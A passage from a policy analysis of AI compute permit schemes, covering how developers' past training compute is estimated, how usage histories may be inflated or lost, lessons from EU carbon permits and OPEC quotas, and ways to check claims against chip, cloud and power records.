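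But the 6 million chip-hours leave out failures, downtime and early performance problems. The developers say that with overheads included, the run would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is 8.8 million chip-hours and puts utilization at 21 percent. If permits were based on past chip-hours, using the larger figure would raise the developers' recorded usage by nearly half, although the model and the data are the same.

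Meta published utilization measurements for Llama 3.1 405B, which an auditor can compare with the utilization implied by its other figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At peak speed, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those hours. The implied utilization is about 35 percent, while Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for different stages of pretraining.

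Downtime could explain part of the gap. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and says that useful training filled more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. A run that reaches 41 percent utilization while active, and is active 90 percent of the time, averages 37 percent. Attention operations could explain the rest, since adding NVIDIA's 9 percent for them raises the implied utilization from 35 to 38 percent. The model card's hours may also include fine-tuning, which usually runs at lower utilization.

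This check would catch a large exaggeration. If Meta had claimed 40 trillion tokens, the same chip-hours would imply a utilization of 89 percent, about twice the highest figure Meta measured. But the check would miss a claim of 18 trillion, which would inflate the total by 15 percent, because the implied utilization of 40 percent looks normal.

### The European Commission's rules

The most detailed official rules for estimating training compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers need them because the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable, which gives its developer extra duties. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

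The European Commission describes both methods and lets developers use either, or any other that is accurate enough. The true figure must, in the developer's best judgement, lie within 30 percent of the reported one. The developer must also document its assumptions and their uncertainty.

An error of 30 percent can greatly distort the division of permits, though it seldom matters for a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is far above 10²⁵ whichever way the error goes. But suppose two companies each used 100 units, and one reports 143 and the other 77. Both reports are within the margin, since 100 is 30 percent below 143 and 30 percent above 77, yet the first company would receive 65 percent of the permits and the second 35 percent. Disclosure standards can allow even larger errors. The criteria in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers publish about pretraining, call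 for compute to one significant figure, so a reported 1 × 10²⁵ could mean almost 1.5 × 10²⁵.

One of the Commission's own examples shows how far the hardware method can go wrong. An unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 50 percent utilization. By the other formula, a model of that size would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest training set in the *UberWeb* table. If it had been trained on that largest set, of 36 trillion tokens, utilization would have been about 16 percent. A regulator that applied a standard 50 percent would credit nearly every developer with more compute than it used, and would overcredit developers with inefficient code the most.

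### Which computations to include

The larger disagreements are about which compute to count. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want developers to count all the compute they use in developing the final system. The Commission's scope is narrower in several places.

| Computation | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
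| Exploratory experiments | No | Yes, with grey areas for basic research |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | Yes |
| Training a reward model | No | Yes |
| Training of another firm's open model that the developer builds on | Yes | No |
| Tests made only to reduce risk | No | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Yes |

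Both sets of rules are meant for thresholds, where a developer gains by making its model look small. Casper and colleagues favour broad counting because it leaves less room to hide compute. When past usage earns permits, a developer gains by overstating its past usage, and broad counting gives it more to exaggerate. Their exemption for safety work, which spares a careful developer extra duties under a threshold, would leave that developer with fewer permits if applied to its usage history.

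A regulator could limit disputes over what counts as training compute by counting the same kinds of compute in the baseline and in later use. A developer that persuades the regulator to count its past experiments would also have to surrender permits for its future ones. It would still gain if experiments made up a larger share of its past compute than of its future compute.

### Experiments and failed runs

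Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of the final runs behind released models with three companies' total research compute spending.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
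| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures are for 2024. The others come from the Chinese companies' stock market filings and cover four quarters in 2024 and 2025. The estimates are rough. MiniMax's share, for example, depends heavily on one video model that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without that model, the share would be about 12 percent.

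Counting experiments changes the companies' shares because, on these figures, they spend different proportions on them. If permits were divided between only OpenAI and MiniMax in proportion to spending, MiniMax would receive 2.7 percent with all research counted and 6.2 percent with only final runs counted. Counting only final runs tends to favour followers, because a leading developer has to try out many ideas, while a follower can copy the ones that worked.

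Denain and Wu caution that they measured dollars, not operations. Experiments usually run at lower utilization than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Suppose final runs take 10 percent of the chip-hours at 35 percent utilization, and experiments take the rest at 15 percent. Final runs then account for 21 percent of the operations. A developer with many experiments would therefore prefer a regulator to count chip-hours rather than operations.

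*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the Swiss model's successor, lists roughly 2 million chip-hours in the logged production runs and 9 million allocated over the whole project. The difference includes experiments, evaluation, later training and some production phases missing from the log, so it doesn't show how many hours went to any one of them. A regulator that wanted to count only final runs would have to sort those 7 million hours after the fact.

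Failed runs are difficult for the same reason. Counting them rewards failure, but excluding them requires a definition of a failed run, which is hard to write because developers often restart a broken run from its last saved state or reuse part of it in another model. A cap on all computing would cover future failed runs, so it makes sense to count past ones in the baseline too. If the cap applied only to large training runs, the regulator could count only runs above a certain size, including those that didn't produce a model.

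### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. Each attempt is called a rollout. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides the compute into three parts: generating the rollouts, evaluating them with a reference copy of the model, and training on them. For a model with P parameters and T tokens of rollouts, these parts take about 2 × P × T, 2 × P × T and 6 × P × T floating-point operations, or 10 × P × T in all. If the developer discards a rollout before training, it uses no training compute, but generating it still takes about 2 × P operations per token.

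Post-training used to take a small share of training compute. In EngGPT2, all training after pretraining and long-context work took under 2 percent of the chip-hours. For Beam, Reflection used 10,500 GB300 chips over four weeks to generate more than 100 million rollouts. If all the chips ran the whole time, they used about 7.1 million chip-hours.

The number of operations this represents is uncertain by a factor of twenty. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If a GB300 peaks at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, Beam's reinforcement learning used between 6 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between a fifth of the compute for pretraining and almost four times as much. Reflection could narrow the range with a log of the tokens in its rollouts. With an invented average of 30,000 tokens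 for each of 100 million rollouts, the model-based formula gives 7 × 10²³, near the bottom of the range. A regulator that counted only pretraining would miss a growing part of training compute.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Many developers train models partly on text that other models wrote. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Llama 3's developers typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best.

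Generating synthetic data can take far more compute than training on it. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters active per token writes a trillion tokens, and the developer uses the best tenth to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP and training on it only 1.2 × 10²². The Commission would count all of this compute if the developer kept the data private, but only the training if the developer published it. This rule is reasonable for a threshold, since anyone can use public data, but in a usage history it would reduce the permits given to developers who share their data.

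In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Casper and colleagues point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, which served as a teacher. The Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models, but the final version excludes them.

A permit regulator can avoid much of this argument by counting computing jobs instead of models. Whether the teacher belongs in the total matters to the Commission because it has to measure the compute that went into a particular model, while a permit regulator measures the compute a company used in a particular year. If the company trained the teacher in that year, the job counts once, however many models later learned from it. Otherwise, a company could claim the teacher's training five times by adding up the totals for five of its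 students. Denain and Wu likewise do not count a base model's compute again for a fine-tuned version.

### Building on another company's model

A start-up can download Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tune it on 10 billion tokens. That takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of what Meta used for pretraining. The European Commission generally counts the compute used to train existing weights toward a new model's total, because a model's abilities come from all of its training. If permits were allocated by past usage, that rule would let hundreds of start-ups each claim Meta's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so each should get credit only for the compute it used itself.

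California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A permit scheme needs such a threshold only if it is limited to large runs, in which case it can apply the same minimum to fine-tuning as to any other job.

### Number formats

NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, twice its peak with the more precise 16-bit numbers. The European Commission counts operations the same way regardless of number format. A developer that switched to 8-bit numbers early could therefore have up to twice the recorded past usage of a rival that ran the same chips for the same time.

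The formats also make it easy to miscalculate compute. If Meta had multiplied its 30.84 million hours by the 8-bit peak but used a utilization measured against the 16-bit peak, its result would have doubled. The model-based formula avoids this error because it doesn't use the chip's speed. A regulator that relies on the hardware formula should ask for the format used in each phase and the peak speed used to calculate each utilization figure.

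It could also give less weight to short numbers, for instance by counting two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation. The two rivals would then have similar histories, but the one that learned to use short numbers would get no credit for its efficiency.

### Scoring a past capability

A regulator that issued capability rights based on developers' history would have to score their old models instead of adding up compute. A developer's capability record can diverge from its compute record. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a developer that started 18 months later could match an earlier model with a quarter of the compute.

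Suppose a developer earns a right if its model scored at least 60 percent on a 200-question test by the cut-off date. A model that would answer 57 percent correctly in the long run passes by luck about one time in five. If its developer may try five fresh sets of questions and submit the best result, the model passes about 70 percent of the time. The regulator would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools a model may use and how long it may reason, since tools and longer reasoning can raise the score without any change to the model.

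One test cannot cover several years of progress, so the regulator would need to put results from easy and hard tests on a common scale. Educational testing has a standard way of doing this, called item response theory. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

A model's ability equals the difficulty of the questions if it gets half of them right, and is one unit higher if it gets 73 percent right.

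The scale becomes unreliable as models approach a perfect score, which researchers call saturation. On a test with 200 equally difficult questions, going from 100 correct answers to 101 raises the estimated ability by 0.02. Going from 198 to 199 raises it by 0.70, 35 times as much. With all 200 correct, the formula gives no finite answer. The regulator then has to add harder questions, and the best models' estimated abilities depend on how well it links the new questions to the old ones.

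Scores can also change when no model has changed. An index of this kind estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models together, so adding new models or tests shifts the estimates for old ones. Correcting mistakes in a test also changes scores. Suppose two models each match the answer key on 80 of 100 questions, and researchers later find that the key is wrong for 10 of them. If the first model matched none of the wrong answers, its score rises to 80 out of 90, or 89 percent. If the second matched eight of them, perhaps because the key had leaked into its training data, its score becomes 72 out of 90, which is still 80 percent. A developer just below the pass mark would have good reason to demand rescoring. The regulator could name a fixed version of the test in the rule, mistakes included, or promise to rescore every developer's old models whenever it corrected the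 test.

### Testing old models again

A regulator can retest an old model years later if the developer kept the weights (the values of the parameters) and the software to run them. For example, it can give a model from 2024 a test written in 2028. The old model cannot have seen the questions in training, so the new test measures it more fairly than many tests from its own time. The regulator can also give all the old models the same test under the same conditions, instead of relying on scores that developers chose to publish.

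The developer must show that the file of model weights is the original. To get more permits, it might fine-tune an old model on questions similar to those in the test, or present a newer model as an old one. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would show that the file is unchanged if the developer had published the fingerprint at the time. For models whose weights were public from the start, the regulator can use an early copy that others kept. A developer that deleted its weights to save storage has only its old scores, and one that served its model together with search and other tools may be unable to rebuild the whole system.

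Past compute can't be measured directly after a training run ends, because the operations leave no trace of how many there were. An auditor can repeat parts of the run from saved records, but otherwise has to rely on what people wrote down at the time. The weights provide only one of the two inputs to the model-based formula, because they show how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens it processed. A model with 405 billion parameters produces a file of the same size whether it trained on 1 trillion tokens or 15.6 trillion.

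## How usage histories come to be false or incomplete

A developer applying for permits may exaggerate its past usage, count the wrong computations, or have lost its records. When the regulator divides a fixed cap, crediting one developer with too much usage reduces the others' shares, even if the mistake was honest.

### Opposite incentives

Developers have an incentive to report low compute figures when rules apply above a threshold, and high figures when permits are allocated by past usage. A developer may therefore have filed a low figure for a training run under the EU's AI Act years before it claims permits for the same run.

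For example, a developer might tell the European Commission that a run took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold of 10²⁵, and later claim 1.5 × 10²⁵ in its permit application. The Commission's 30 percent margin allows a true figure of up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which doesn't cover the difference. The two figures may cover different computations, since the Commission leaves out exploratory experiments that a permit scheme might include. In that case the developer should be able to list experiments that add up to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Otherwise at least one figure is wrong, and the developer can defend the higher one only by admitting that it misinformed the Commission. The earlier filing doesn't prove that the lower figure is right, because the developer had a reason to understate it.

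Public statements are harder to interpret because companies make them for different reasons. A company raising money might boast about the size of its cluster or how cheaply it trained its model. An old statement is most useful against a usage claim when the company had a reason to exaggerate its compute at the time but still gave a lower figure than it now claims.

Once the scheme starts, companies must surrender permits for their current usage, so they again gain by reporting less. A company that used 100 units both before and after the start might claim 120 for the baseline and then report 80. If it owns as many chips as before, it will have trouble explaining why its usage fell by a third. Using the same calculation method for both periods would help too, because an assumption such as high utilization would then raise both the baseline claim and the number of permits the company must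 later surrender.

### Faults and the traces they leave

A developer can inflate its total by overstating the tokens, chips or hours in its records. Large exaggerations conflict with physical limits and with other records. A company with 10,000 chips has at most 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and no company gets close to that limit, because chips break down and sit idle. A company that exaggerated heavily would also have electricity bills and chip purchases too small for the usage it claimed. An exaggeration of 10 or 15 percent may not be detectable.

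When two companies claim the same usage, each application can look correct on its own. Suppose a data centre supplied 8 million chip-hours in the baseline period. Its owner claims 6 million and its customers claim 5 million, so at least 3 million hours have been claimed twice. If the owner had claimed 4 million and the customers together had claimed 4 million, the total would not exceed the hours supplied, even if both claims covered the same 4 million hours. To detect this, the regulator would have to match individual jobs by date and chip serial number.

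A developer gains from mislabelling computation only if the scheme treats some kinds differently from others. If a regulator allocated permits by past usage under Bornstein and Bedi's cap on inference, a developer would gain by labelling old training runs as inference, while under a cap on training it would gain by doing the reverse. The two usually look different in detailed logs. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks and regularly saves the model's parameters, whereas the load from users rises and falls during the day. A developer might also pass off idle time as training, but idle chips draw much less power than busy ones. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because generating rollouts is the same computation as inference, so an honest developer could label it as either.

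Some claims describe real usage in the wrong period. If a steady run lasted from 1 December to 28 February and the baseline period ended on 31 December, only 31 of its 90 days count. A developer that claims the whole run is claiming almost three times as much computing as it did in December, and would have needed almost three times as many chips to do it. The dates on the saved parameters would also reveal the false claim, unless somebody altered them. A developer that actually does a run earlier to build up its usage history creates no false records.

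Many gaps will have innocent causes. Developers delete logs to save storage, sell old chips and go out of business, and the engineers who knew what a job was for leave. Routine deletion usually removes everything older than a certain date, whether or not it would have helped the company. A gap is more suspicious if it covers only the months when the company's electricity bills were low, or if the deletions began after legislators proposed the scheme. If a company has closed, its liquidator or cloud provider may still have the invoices, though these show what the company rented, not how heavily it used the chips.

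### The first European carbon permits

In the first phase of the EU carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, most governments gave out permits without verified records of what each plant had emitted. Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006), in *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, studied how ten countries allocated them. These countries had reasonably good national emissions figures, calculated from energy statistics. But EU law required them to allocate permits to individual plants, and for most plants the data did not exist. This surprised nearly everyone, and countries with a long history of environmental regulation, such as Germany and Sweden, had as much trouble as Spain and Italy. Only Denmark, which already had its own carbon market, largely avoided the problem.

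The EU adopted the law in 2003 and wanted the allocation plans by March 2004. Governments often lacked the legal power to demand data in time, so they relied on data that companies volunteered. Where officials had earlier figures for a plant, these could differ from the company's submission by up to 20 percent. Buchner and colleagues nevertheless believe that companies cooperated in good faith. A plant that sent no data would have received no permits, and because the total was fixed, companies worried about their competitors' allocations as well as their own.

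The missing data also limited the choice of baseline. Germany wanted to use 1990 emissions, which would have rewarded plants that cut emissions early, but by 2003 nobody could reconstruct reliable 1990 figures for individual plants. Britain, Sweden and Denmark could go back as far as 1998, but most countries had to use the preceding few years. A compute regulator could face the same conflict, because early years are the safest from manipulation but developers have had the most time to lose the logs from them.

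Governments also relied heavily on unreliable forecasts of future emissions. The first verified figures, published in 2006, showed a surplus of permits, and the price fell sharply. Harrison and colleagues describe much of the first phase as a period of high volatility followed by low prices, which they suggest may have weakened companies' incentive to cut emissions.

Optimistic forecasts and real cuts in emissions would also have produced a surplus, so the surplus is not in itself evidence that companies had inflated their histories. Without a verified baseline, it was hard to tell how much each cause had contributed.

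Overstated usage histories can loosen a compute cap if the regulator bases the cap on them. Suppose developers used 1,000 units in the baseline year but claim 1,200, and the regulator sets the cap at 90 percent of claimed usage. The cap is then 1,080 units, 80 more than the developers used in the baseline year.

### OPEC's oil reserves

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has tried since 1982 to support the price of oil by setting production quotas for its members. Over the next few years, several members announced large increases in their reserves, the oil they could still extract. The figures in the table, in billions of barrels, come from *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), an article by a former OPEC researcher.

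| Country | Sudden increase | Reserves stated afterwards | Oil extracted in those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 85 (1988) | about 261 (1991–97) | 20.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 64 (1986) | 98.1 (1987–95) | 6.7 |
| Iran | 34 (1986) | 92.9 (1986–93) | 8.3 |
| Iraq | 28 (1987) | 100 (1987–95) | 4.3 |
| Kuwait | 26 (1984) | 96.5 (1991–2002) | 7.8 |

The increases add up to 237 billion barrels. The Christian Science Monitor's *Does OPEC really have 80 percent of the world's oil?* uses American data, which show most of the jumps a year or two later. In those data, Kuwait's reserves grew by 39 percent in a single year, and the United Arab Emirates' by 196 percent.

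The years after the jumps are almost as suspicious. Kuwait extracted 7.8 billion barrels over twelve years, but its stated reserves did not change. New discoveries can replace extracted oil, but they are unlikely to match it exactly every year. Carnegie Endowment (2008) describes a country that announced reserve additions almost equal to its production year after year, and calls the practice a transparent fabrication. A developer whose reported usage stayed the same every quarter while it bought chips and released new models would deserve similar questions.

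Another possible explanation for Kuwait's jump is that the new figure counted all the oil it had ever discovered, including what it had already extracted. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Just how much oil does the Middle East really have*, Kuwait raised its stated reserves from 64 to 90 billion barrels in 1985, after extracting about 21.5 billion. Adding the extracted oil to the earlier reserves gives 85.5 billion barrels, which is close to the new figure. The equivalent for compute would be a developer reporting all the compute it had ever used for a model when the regulator asked about one year.

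OPEC had no settled formula for quotas, though commentators usually blame the quotas for these increases and some write that quotas depended partly on reserves. In 1986 its members considered eight criteria, including reserves, production capacity, past production and population, but could not agree on how to use them. MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988), from the oil trade press, reports that the search for a "scientific" formula had failed. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* (2003) explains the increases as positioning "in anticipation of a quota system". If that is right, members inflated their figures for a rule that OPEC never adopted. AI companies might similarly pad their records while legislators are still debating permits.

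Outsiders could not easily check the figures. According to research cited by Owen et al. (2010), the data OPEC's secretariat publishes had never been independently audited. But a 1989 report to the US Department of Energy concluded that OPEC's capacity to produce oil had fallen by 36 percent since 1979 (Los Angeles Times, *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979*). Reserves could really have grown while capacity fell, because capacity also depends on wells and equipment. Still, a regulator would have good reason to look more closely at a company whose claimed compute usage rose while its stock of working chips shrank.

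According to Oil & Gas Journal, the inflation had also made reserve figures useless for any quota system by 2003 and made it harder for other exporters to join. A compute regulator that accepts doubtful usage histories in the first round could have the same difficulty bringing in new companies or countries later.

### OPEC's outside review

In November 2025, OPEC+, which includes OPEC's members and allies such as Russia, agreed to base future production targets on an outside assessment of each country's capacity. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) defines capacity as the highest average daily output that a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance. The American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton assessed most of the members. Because of sanctions, a non-American firm was to assess Russia and Venezuela.

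The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq insists it can produce 5.2 million, and Kazakhstan also considers its result too low. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) report in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that OPEC+ had planned to use the results at its meeting on 29 November 2026 but put off the decision until June 2027. Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026) reports that OPEC+ officially endorsed the review as a reference for the 2027 baselines and noted that some countries wanted more talks with the consultants.

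Iraq's claim is only 6 percent above the consultants' figure, a small gap compared with the jumps of the 1980s. The International Energy Agency's estimate of 4.87 million, quoted in Fakti.bg's *Iraq disputes OPEC+ assessment of its oil capacity*, also supports the consultants' figure. But capacity is easier to check than reserves. *OPEC's challenge* proposed that every country prove its capacity by producing as much as it could for 30 days each year. A developer cannot prove its past usage this way, because running 100 units today does not show that it ran 100 units in the baseline period.

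Iraq also reported to OPEC that it produced almost 4.9 million barrels a day in October 2026, while OPEC's outside sources put the figure at 4.491 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*. A country with a quota normally has a reason to report less than it produces, but Iraq reported a figure well above its quota. High output would support its claim to a higher capacity. The discrepancy does not prove that Iraq exaggerated, but it is what one would expect if a country cared more about its future baseline than about appearing to comply now.

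The dispute also shows the limits of good measurement. Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota* (2026) reports that, the day after the meeting, an Iraqi deputy prime minister said his country was negotiating for a quota of 5.9 million, more than Iraq had said it could produce. Iraq had threatened earlier in the year to leave OPEC, which Angola had left in 2024 and the United Arab Emirates in May 2026. A developer can't easily leave a national permit scheme without moving abroad, but a country could leave an international one.

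### Crediting an incomplete record

A regulator needs a rule for gaps in usage records before it sees the claims, or it will have to bargain with each company separately. One reasonable rule is to give full credit for a complete record, credit at the low end of the estimated usage range for a partial record, and a small fixed minimum to a company that was active in the baseline period but has no records.

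Suppose a developer claims 100 units, but its surviving invoices and logs, combined with outside records, show only that it used between 60 and 110. The developer gets credit for 60, the minimum the evidence establishes. If it finds the missing logs before the appeals deadline, the regulator can raise the figure.

The rule fits into one formula. Let K be the claim, L the lowest usage that the evidence supports, and m the minimum:

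credited usage = max(m, min(K, L)).

L equals the recorded usage if the record is complete and zero if there is no record. A developer gains nothing by claiming more usage than it can support. However, a claim above the top of the range, such as 130 in this example, should prompt an investigation.

If the regulator credited the midpoint of the range, 85, a developer that had used 70 units and had complete records could raise its credit from 70 to 85 by deleting some of them. Under the low-end rule, deleting them would reduce its credit. As long as the true figure lies within the range, the low end cannot exceed it, so a developer cannot gain credit by destroying records. For the same reason, the regulator should interpret missing records in the way that gives the developer the least credit. Otherwise a developer could submit its rental invoices and withhold the logs showing that half the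 chips sat idle.

The minimum weakens this protection for very small users, since a company that used less than the minimum gets the same credit with or without records. It also gives owners a reason to register several companies, as they did under the EU's refrigerant quotas. The regulator should keep the minimum small, grant it only once per owner, and ask for some proof that the company was computing at all, such as a single cloud bill.

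The rule must also state the range's confidence level. If the errors are normally distributed and there is a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 60 and 110, there is a 50 percent chance that it lies between about 75 and 95. The developer's credit would rise from 60 to about 75 just because the regulator chose the narrower range.

A related problem arises if the regulator applies the rule to each run separately. Suppose a developer did 25 runs, each using 4 units, give or take 1. The low ends add up to 75. But if the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total is 100, give or take 5, so the developer should get 95. If all 25 estimates depend on the same doubtful assumption about utilization, the errors do not cancel, and 75 is the right figure.

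The EU's first phase was stricter than this rule, since a plant without data got nothing. For Iran, whose capacity neither firm was to assess, OPEC+ chose a fallback closer to the low-end rule. Iran's figure for 2027 is its average output from August to October 2026, as measured by outside sources. A country can't produce more than its capacity, so measured output is a safe low estimate. But with a war under way in the Gulf, that output may be far below what Iran could produce in peacetime.

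### Whether the rule favours large companies

Large companies can afford the staff and software to keep good records, so they would probably lose less under this rule than start-ups and universities. Europe's experience gives this objection some support. Most countries ignored early emissions cuts, and the few that rewarded them did so only for companies that had the data and could make a convincing case. Buchner and colleagues also expected reporting and verification to cost small plants too much relative to their emissions, but they add that similar size limits in American schemes had not caused noticeable problems.

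The way the regulator divides the cap can make the disadvantage worse. In this invented example, three companies each used 100 units and the cap is 240.

| Record | Credited usage | Permits if the whole cap is divided | Permits at 0.8 per credited unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 145 | 80 |
| Partial | 60 | 87 | 48 |
| None | 5 | 7 | 4 |

If the regulator divides the whole cap by credited usage, the company with the complete record gets 145 permits, far more than it needs to repeat its past usage. It gains from its rivals' lost logs and has a reason to challenge every document they submit. At a fixed rate of 0.8 permits per credited unit, it gets 80, as it would have if all three records were complete. This leaves the regulator with 108 permits. It can use some to correct allocations when companies find more evidence, and auction the rest or add them to the set-aside. To set the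 rate, the regulator needs an estimate of the industry's total usage. The estimate should come from outside sources, because companies could otherwise lower everyone's rate by exaggerating their usage.

Small companies can have good records too. A start-up that rented all its compute can ask its cloud provider for the bills, and the provider has little reason to exaggerate a former customer's usage if the provider gets no permits for that usage. By contrast, a large developer with its own data centres may have millions of chip-hours of old experiments that nobody labelled.

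The regulator can accept simpler evidence from small users, too. The American sulphur dioxide market generally exempted small plants from continuous monitoring and let them calculate their emissions from the fuel they burned. Overcrediting small users adds little to the total when a few large users account for most of the usage. In Britain, the smallest 80 percent of sites in the carbon market produced 6 percent of the emissions. If small AI companies accounted for 6 percent of compute and the regulator credited them with 50 percent more than they used, total credited usage would rise by 3 percent.

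These measures would help least when a small company owned its machines, kept few logs and has since sold the machines. It might receive only the minimum allocation even if its claim is true. The regulator could make an exception for such companies, but it could not distinguish their claims from invented ones.

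## Checking a claim against outside records

A developer's own logs are the most detailed record of its past usage, but the developer controls them. Chip makers, cloud providers, electricity suppliers and accountants keep other records, which the developer would find harder to alter. Most of these show how many chips existed, who rented them, how much power they drew or what they cost, rather than how many operations they ran, so an auditor has to work out how much compute the developer could have used.

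### Chip sales and the balance check

A regulator can start by adding up all the claims. Together, the applicants cannot have used more compute than the installed chips could have supplied:

total claimed chip-hours ≤ working chips × hours in the baseline period.

The number of working chips has to be estimated mostly from sales figures. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and about 16 million of these were running, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. For the second number, Epoch AI assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold, but the actual delay is uncertain. Chip makers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the finished servers then have to reach a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that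 CoreWeave, a cloud company, had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks by late 2025. But earlier that year, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months.

The date of the chip count matters too. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. With steady growth at that rate, the average capacity over a year is 58 percent of the capacity at the end of the year. Sixteen million chips running all year would supply 140 billion chip-hours, but a stock that grew to 16 million at that rate during the year would supply about 82 billion.

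Checking claims against the worldwide total would catch little overstatement. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025. If only those five applied for permits, they could all double their claims without exceeding the worldwide total.

The check is much stricter for a single site. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre had about 110,000 GB200 chips online by October 2025. Those chips could supply at most 243 million chip-hours in the last three months of the year. If companies claimed 300 million for that site and period, at least one claim would be wrong, though the total would not show which.

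### Cloud invoices and usage meters

Cloud providers bill customers by type of chip and length of use, so they already hold much of the information an auditor needs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judge that customers would find these billing records very difficult or impossible to alter. Providers bill some machines by the second or hour and others by the day or month.

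An invoice sets only an upper limit on usage, because customers often pay for chips whether or not they use them. Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If permits are allocated by the number of operations performed, a company that ran its rented chips at 10 percent utilization could report 40 percent, claiming four times its real usage while staying within the invoice's limit.

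Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which multiplies rented capacity by an assumed utilization, from an empirical one. To make an empirical estimate, a provider can read counters in the chips that record executed instructions, or measure the data that moves through memory and between machines. Some providers already collect such figures to maintain their service. They see less when a customer rents "bare metal", which is whole machines on which the customer runs all the software. Providers keep records for as long as the law or their business requires, so they will probably keep invoices longer than utilization data.

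These measurements can also help distinguish training from inference, which matters if the scheme covers only one. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial data centre would have. Even a 5 percent error would put 5 million of every 100 million chip-hours in the wrong category.

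### Electricity and the power check

Power limits how many chips a site can run. Suppose a data centre has 100 MW for computing equipment and fills it with H100s. Each chip needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and network, so the site holds about 71,000. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a year has 31.5 million seconds. At 40 percent utilization, the hardware formula gives

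71,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 31.5 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A larger claim for that site and year needs explaining, but it could be true if the site used newer chips. Epoch AI puts the GB200 at 2.09 kW and counts it as 2.53 H100s, so the same 100 MW would power about 48,000 GB200s, which would perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer could also have used 8-bit numbers or reached a higher utilization. But even at 100 percent utilization, the H100s could not have performed more than 2.2 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations, so a claim that they did would be false.

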